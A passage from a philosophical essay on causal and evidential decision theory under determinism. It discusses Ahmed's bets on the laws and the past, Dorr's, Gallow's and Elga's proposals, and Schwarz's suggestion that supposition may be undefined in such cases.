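The last step is doubtful. If the laws are not S, DL could also be true whatever you do, and in such worlds lowering would be better. Given your strong evidence for DL, it is hard to see why these worlds should get less weight.

Kment has a cleaner example, in which the bet is on whether the laws of nature, whatever they are, combined with the state our universe was actually in at noon yesterday, entail that you lower your hand. On Dorr's view, if you had chosen differently, the laws would have been the same and the state would have been different, but the bet would still refer to the actual state. So your choice makes no difference to whether the proposition is true, and with Ahmed's payoffs, raising your hand comes out $9 better than lowering it. Yet if determinism is true, everyone who raises a hand loses $1. Someone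 who adopts Dorr's counterfactuals only to avoid Ahmed's conclusion would therefore face much the same problem.

Ahmed complains that a theory based on non-causal dependence does not deserve to be called causal decision theory. Dorr replies that the name doesn't matter. One can still motivate the theory by its verdicts in Newcomb's problem and by the natural thought that you would get $1,000 more if you took both boxes, whatever is in the opaque one. The name also has historical support. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow argues that all the founders of CDT endorsed theories based on counterfactuals and differed mainly in how they interpreted them. But Gallow also notes that one founder, Brian Skyrms, used counterfactuals that explicitly hold fixed everything your choice does not causally influence. Dorr's counterfactuals don't do that, so Ahmed's complaint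 has some basis.

Schwarz partly agrees with Ahmed here, because he thinks Dorr's version goes against some of the ideas that motivate CDT. He would still prefer it to EDT, and it gives the answer he wants in the bet on the laws. But he does not adopt it, and leans towards thinking that there may be no fact about what you should do in either of Ahmed's cases.

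## The bet on the laws, and whether the theory should stay silent

In Betting on the Laws, Ahmed's companion case, you again choose between raising your hand, which affirms S, and lowering it, which denies S. You have strong evidence for S, and you only want to say what is true. Ahmed thinks you obviously should affirm S, and Schwarz agrees. Schwarz calls this case the real challenge to CDT because here the theory seems to conflict with his own judgement as well as Ahmed's.

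The case is also harder to dismiss as far-fetched, because it doesn't require strange desires about the distant past. A physicist who has to say whether a well-supported deterministic theory is true is in roughly this position.

### How denying S comes out ahead

The argument for denial holds the past fixed and lets the laws vary, as Lewis's account of counterfactuals does. Suppose your credence is 0.9 in S and 0.5 in DL, and the two are independent. You value speaking truly at 1 and speaking falsely at 0.

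If DL is true, S implies that you lower your hand. If you raised it, S would be false and you would have affirmed a falsehood. If you lower it, you deny S and have a 0.1 chance of speaking truly, since S might be false anyway. If DL is false, S implies that you raise your hand. Raising it then gives you a 0.9 chance of speaking truly, but if you lowered it, S would be false and your denial would be correct.

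| | DL is true (0.5) | DL is false (0.5) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise (affirm S) | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Lower (deny S) | 0.1 | 1 | 0.55 |

Lowering is ahead by 0.1, which is your credence that S is false. The margin always equals that credence, whatever you think about DL. So someone who is 99.9 per cent sure of S should still deny it, though the margin is only 0.001.

If your choice is no evidence about S, raising has a value of 0.9 under EDT and lowering has a value of 0.1. Williamson and Sandgren observe that CDT gives the same values if you hold S fixed instead of the past. You have no more control over the laws than over the past, so it is hard to see why CDT should let the laws vary.

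*Decision-making under determinism* illustrates how odd it would be to follow the advice to deny S. Suppose you lower your hand to deny S, and a colleague who raised theirs to affirm it asks whether you really reject S despite all the evidence. You would have to reply that you accept S, but that it would have been false if you had raised your hand, so you couldn't have answered truly either way. You could add that your colleague should be grateful, because if you had raised your hand, their answer would have been false too.

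### A bet on the laws and the past together

Dorr's counterfactuals hold the laws fixed and so give the right answer about S, but they cause similar trouble for bets on the past. Schwarz has a harder case, which you can't solve by choosing whether to hold the laws or the past fixed. In *Two Puzzles About Truthfulness*, you have strong evidence for both S and H, where H describes the exact initial state of the universe. You must affirm or deny the two together.

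Since S is deterministic, S and H together entail either that you affirm them or that you don't. If they entail that you don't, an affirmation would certainly be false, whereas a denial might be true. If they entail that you do, a denial would certainly be true, whereas an affirmation might be false. Either way, it seems you should deny them.

EDT has the same problem, because it also recommends denial. Suppose S and H entail that you raise your hand to affirm them, and your credence that both are true is 0.9. If they are not both true, you think you are equally likely to raise or lower your hand, so your credence that you will raise it is 0.95. Conditional on raising it, the probability that S and H are both true is 0.9 divided by 0.95, or about 0.947. Conditional on lowering it, your denial is certain to be true, so lowering is worth 1 and raising only about 0.947.

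Schwarz assumes that you should affirm S and H, but this is less obvious than in the simpler bet. If you know that S and H entail that you affirm them, you know that anyone in your position who denies them is right. Ahmed gives the same kind of reason for lowering your hand in Betting on the Past. If you can't work out what S and H entail, your choice may give you almost no evidence about them, and EDT can then recommend affirming them. But probability theory normally assumes that agents are logically perfect, and an agent who can't work this out is not.

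### Outcomes that cannot happen

In 2014, Schwarz suggested that we might stop evaluating options by considering possible situations in which you choose them. In Leonard Savage's 1954 version of decision theory, you list the possible states of the world and assign an outcome to each combination of a state and an act. Schwarz proposed treating S and H as one state, and assigning it an outcome even for the act it excludes. In that state, you speak truly if you affirm S and H, and falsely if you deny them. Most of your credence is in that state, so you should affirm them.

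The outcome for denial is hard to justify, since there is no possible world where S and H are both true and entail that you affirm them, yet you deny them. Schwarz considers the idea that the laws also specify the results of interventions, as in Judea Pearl's causal models. The laws and the past would then imply that you raise your hand, and also that you would speak falsely if an intervention made you lower it instead. The falsehood would follow from the convention that a lowered hand means denial, and would not be an effect of lowering it.

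Schwarz also tries this with Skyrms's version of CDT, which weighs outcomes by their chance conditional on each act. If S and H entail that you raise your hand, lowering it has zero chance, so the usual formula for conditional chance divides by zero. One can instead treat conditional chances as basic and set the chance of speaking falsely, given that you lower your hand, to 1.

Neither approach satisfies Schwarz. Suppose S and H would both still be true if you lowered your hand. The outcome is then contradictory, and it's unclear what value to give it. If we accept separately that each would still be true but refuse to combine them, it's unclear how to work out the value of lowering your hand.

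Williamson and Sandgren try to answer these questions with Daniel Nolan's theory of counterfactuals, which includes impossible worlds. If S and the past determine that you affirm S, the closest world where you deny S is an impossible one with the same laws and past. You would therefore speak truly by affirming S if and only if S is true, and affirming it is again worth 0.9.

They have to keep the impossibility small, because otherwise the closest world where you deny S might be one where you also affirm it, and you could still win there. They therefore propose that, other things being equal, additional impossibilities make a world less similar to ours. They value an impossible world by the outcomes that hold in it, and accept that you can't always combine two counterfactuals into one. This works well enough if you care only about whether you spoke truly. If you also want your movements to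 obey S, the value is less clear, because in the impossible world they both do and don't.

Impossible worlds would give Schwarz both answers he finds intuitive. If DL and S would stay the same whatever you did, you should affirm S in Betting on the Laws and raise your hand in Betting on the Past. Williamson and Sandgren avoid the second result only by adding their rule about ignoring unlawful outcomes. Schwarz doesn't adopt impossible worlds because of their drawbacks.

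### When the theory gives no answer

Williamson and Sandgren also offer a solution that doesn't use impossible worlds. If your bet is rigidly on the laws of our world, your choice makes no difference to whether S holds in our world, and CDT recommends affirming S. If the bet is on the laws of whichever world you would be in, they deny that you face a genuine decision.

Their reason is the principle that "you can't make a difference to how you can make a difference". Suppose S is true and you affirm it. On Lewis's account, you would also have spoken truly by denying S, because S would then have been false. But in the world where you deny S, you would not necessarily speak truly by affirming it. So your choice affects what each option would achieve, but the theory is supposed to treat what they would achieve as independent of your choice.

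Williamson and Sandgren explain our intuition as a response to the rigid bet. This explanation is plausible for scientists who want to know the actual laws, but less satisfying for someone who just wants their own statement to be true. That person seems to have an easy choice, yet can't use the theory to make it.

James Joyce takes a related approach in his 2016 review of Ahmed's book. As Fusco explains it, Joyce argues that if S is true, one of your options is physically impossible, so you don't really have a decision to make and can ignore the possibilities where S is true. In the remaining possibilities S is false, so denying it is correct, and Schwarz notes that Joyce ends up defending denial. Whether you should affirm S then depends only on possibilities to which you give a credence of 0.1.

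As Ahmed pointed out, some versions of CDT, including Skyrms's, give no verdict even without an extra condition. McNamara attributes this to their use of complete descriptions of the relevant facts outside your control. Under determinism, such a description can include both the laws and the past, which together rule out one of your options and leave it without a value. McNamara thinks giving no verdict is even worse than giving the wrong one.

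Schwarz nevertheless prefers a version of this response. He is tempted to say that there is no fact of the matter about what you should do in Betting on the Laws or Betting on the Past, because subjunctive supposition may be undefined for the propositions in these cases. He doesn't develop this suggestion in the post, but says he might return to it.

The suggestion conflicts with both of Schwarz's intuitions. If there is no fact about what to do in Betting on the Past, it isn't true that you should raise your hand, although he could give up that weak preference fairly easily. It would be harder for him to give up the judgement that you should affirm S, which he had said was "surely" right. CDT would no longer recommend denying S, but it wouldn't recommend affirming it either.

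Schwarz would also need to limit the cases in which supposition is undefined. In a 2019 post, *Why would you do that?*, he worries about how exactly to spell out CDT, and one of his examples doesn't depend on determinism. Someone who is afraid of heights stays away from a cliff edge. If we suppose that they go to the edge, we might imagine them without the fear, which makes going look better than it is. Or we might imagine that a glitch in their brain sends them there, in which case they would probably turn round and seek medical advice. Neither seems to be the case we should consider. If such difficulties made supposition undefined, CDT would give no advice about many ordinary choices.

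### Elga's proof

Elga proves that no theory that values options by supposing them, whether it is a form of EDT or of CDT, can recommend both affirming S and raising your hand in Betting on the Past. Elga's version of the second case swaps raising and lowering, but the proof works the same way with Schwarz's version:

1. To recommend affirming S, the theory must make S more probable if you raise your hand than its negation is if you lower it. The probability of S if you raise your hand and its probability if you lower it must therefore add up to more than 1.
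2. If S is true, DL is false if you raise your hand and true if you lower it. So the probability that DL is false if you raise your hand, plus the probability that DL is true if you lower it, must also exceed 1.
3. DL is therefore more probable if you lower your hand than if you raise it. If you care enough about DL, the theory recommends lowering.

For example, suppose S has a probability of 0.9 on either supposition. The probability of DL is then at most 0.1 if you raise your hand and at least 0.9 if you lower it. If DL is worth $100 to you and raising your hand is itself worth $9, the expected value of raising it is at most $19 and that of lowering it is at least $90. If DL is worth only $11, raising your hand can have a slightly higher expected value. But according to the causalist argument, you should raise your hand however much you care about DL, because you can't affect it.

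Schwarz finds these two answers intuitive. Elga treats the answer about the past as a core commitment of CDT, and admits he wishes he didn't have to choose.

The proof assumes that supposing an option always gives you a full set of probabilities, so it doesn't apply if some suppositions are undefined. But the theory then gives neither answer. The proof also doesn't apply if the theory allows impossible worlds, because S and DL can then be true together even if you raise your hand, and this approach does give both answers.

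Another of Elga's results supports Schwarz's suggestion. Suppose we require your credences in S and DL to stay the same whichever option you suppose, since you control neither. If you raise your hand, S can be true only if DL is false, so your credence in S can't exceed your credence that DL is false. If you lower it, S can be true only if DL is true, so your credence in S can't exceed your credence in DL, and therefore can't be more than one half. If you think S is more likely than not, no way of supposing the options meets the requirement. This may be why supposition is undefined here, although one could also conclude that the requirement is too strict.

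Fusco replies to Elga that your credences change as you deliberate, because leaning towards an act makes you more confident that the laws and the past predicted it. Your credences when you act may therefore differ between the two cases, but the proof uses the same credences for both.

McNamara argues that what we hold fixed depends on which questions are salient. In Betting on the Laws, we hold fixed whether S is true, so you should affirm S. In Betting on the Past, competing questions leave the counterfactuals indeterminate, and on his theory, as on evidential decision theory (EDT), you should lower your hand.

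### Gallow and combined bets

In *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, Gallow tries to hold both the laws and the past fixed. Gallow accepts that no law would have been violated if you had chosen differently, and also that the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same if you had chosen differently. But Gallow denies that we can always combine these claims to conclude that, if you had chosen differently, both would have been the case. CDT can then recommend betting on the laws you believe in, and also betting on the initial conditions you believe in.

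Schwarz raised eleven objections in a 2023 post, *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*. The last concerns someone who is confident about both the laws and the initial conditions. One deal pays them $1 if no law is violated and costs them $1 otherwise. A second deal offers the same stakes on their being right about the initial conditions. On Gallow's theory, they should accept each deal. A deal combining the two pays $2 if they are right about both, nothing if they are right about only one, and costs $2 if they are wrong about both. (Schwarz gives the payoffs as $2, $1 and $0, which don't match the sum of the two deals.) Gallow's causal models can't represent the combined deal, because they require every combination of their variables' values to be possible. Schwarz asks how it could be rational to accept the two deals separately but not together.

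Gallow replied in the comments that this was a nice argument but remained undecided. It can be rational to pay 50 cents for a $1 bet that a coin won't land heads, or for a $1 bet that it won't land tails, but not for a bet that it will do neither. This doesn't fully answer Schwarz, because his combined deal only adds the payoffs. If you add the two coin bets, you pay $1 and get $1 back, which is reasonable.

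The objection doesn't apply directly to Schwarz's own suggestion, because if there is no fact about whether to accept either deal, it is consistent to have no answer for the combination. But combined payoffs raise a different problem for him. Suppose you get $1,000 for raising your hand, on top of a $1 prize for speaking truly about S. You should obviously raise it, yet if S has no probability once you suppose an option, neither option has an exact expected value. Schwarz could allow a verdict whenever one option is better however we fill in the missing probabilities. That would settle this case while still leaving both of Ahmed's cases without an answer.

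### Options without causes

Schwarz returns to the puzzle in *The Mystery of Agency*, a chapter for a volume on the epistemology of ability (how we know what we can do). In his example, Jocasta believes that the universe obeys certain deterministic laws. Someone asks her whether it does, and since she wants to tell the truth, she says yes. That seems right, but on Lewis's account she would also have told the truth if she had said no.

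Schwarz connects the puzzle to the way we ordinarily evaluate choices. Jack can take a bus into town for £2 or hire a limousine for £2,000. He would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich, but that is no reason to hire it. We consider what would follow from his choice and ignore what would have led to it, as if the choice had no causes, even though we know that choices have them.

To explain why we might think this way, Schwarz imagines designing a robot. The robot chooses between basic motor commands and learns that one of them usually raises its left arm. In the robot's representation of the world, the command is logically independent of any real event, including the signal that moves the arm. The robot also has no beliefs about what would have caused it to choose a different command. This is useful, since we wouldn't want the robot to choose a command just because it prefers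 the past that would go with that command, or to think that different commands come with different laws.

Schwarz suspects that people work in roughly the same way. If so, our picture of ourselves as making uncaused choices is a useful fiction, and it might be impractical to replace it with a model of ourselves as physical systems. Jocasta's case remains puzzling. A command may be logically independent of her answer, but the laws and the past still entail what she says. If a different command would have made her say no, we again have to ask whether the laws or the past would have been different. Schwarz accepts that such cases may stump us, but thinks we needn't worry too much about them once we realise the picture is a fiction.
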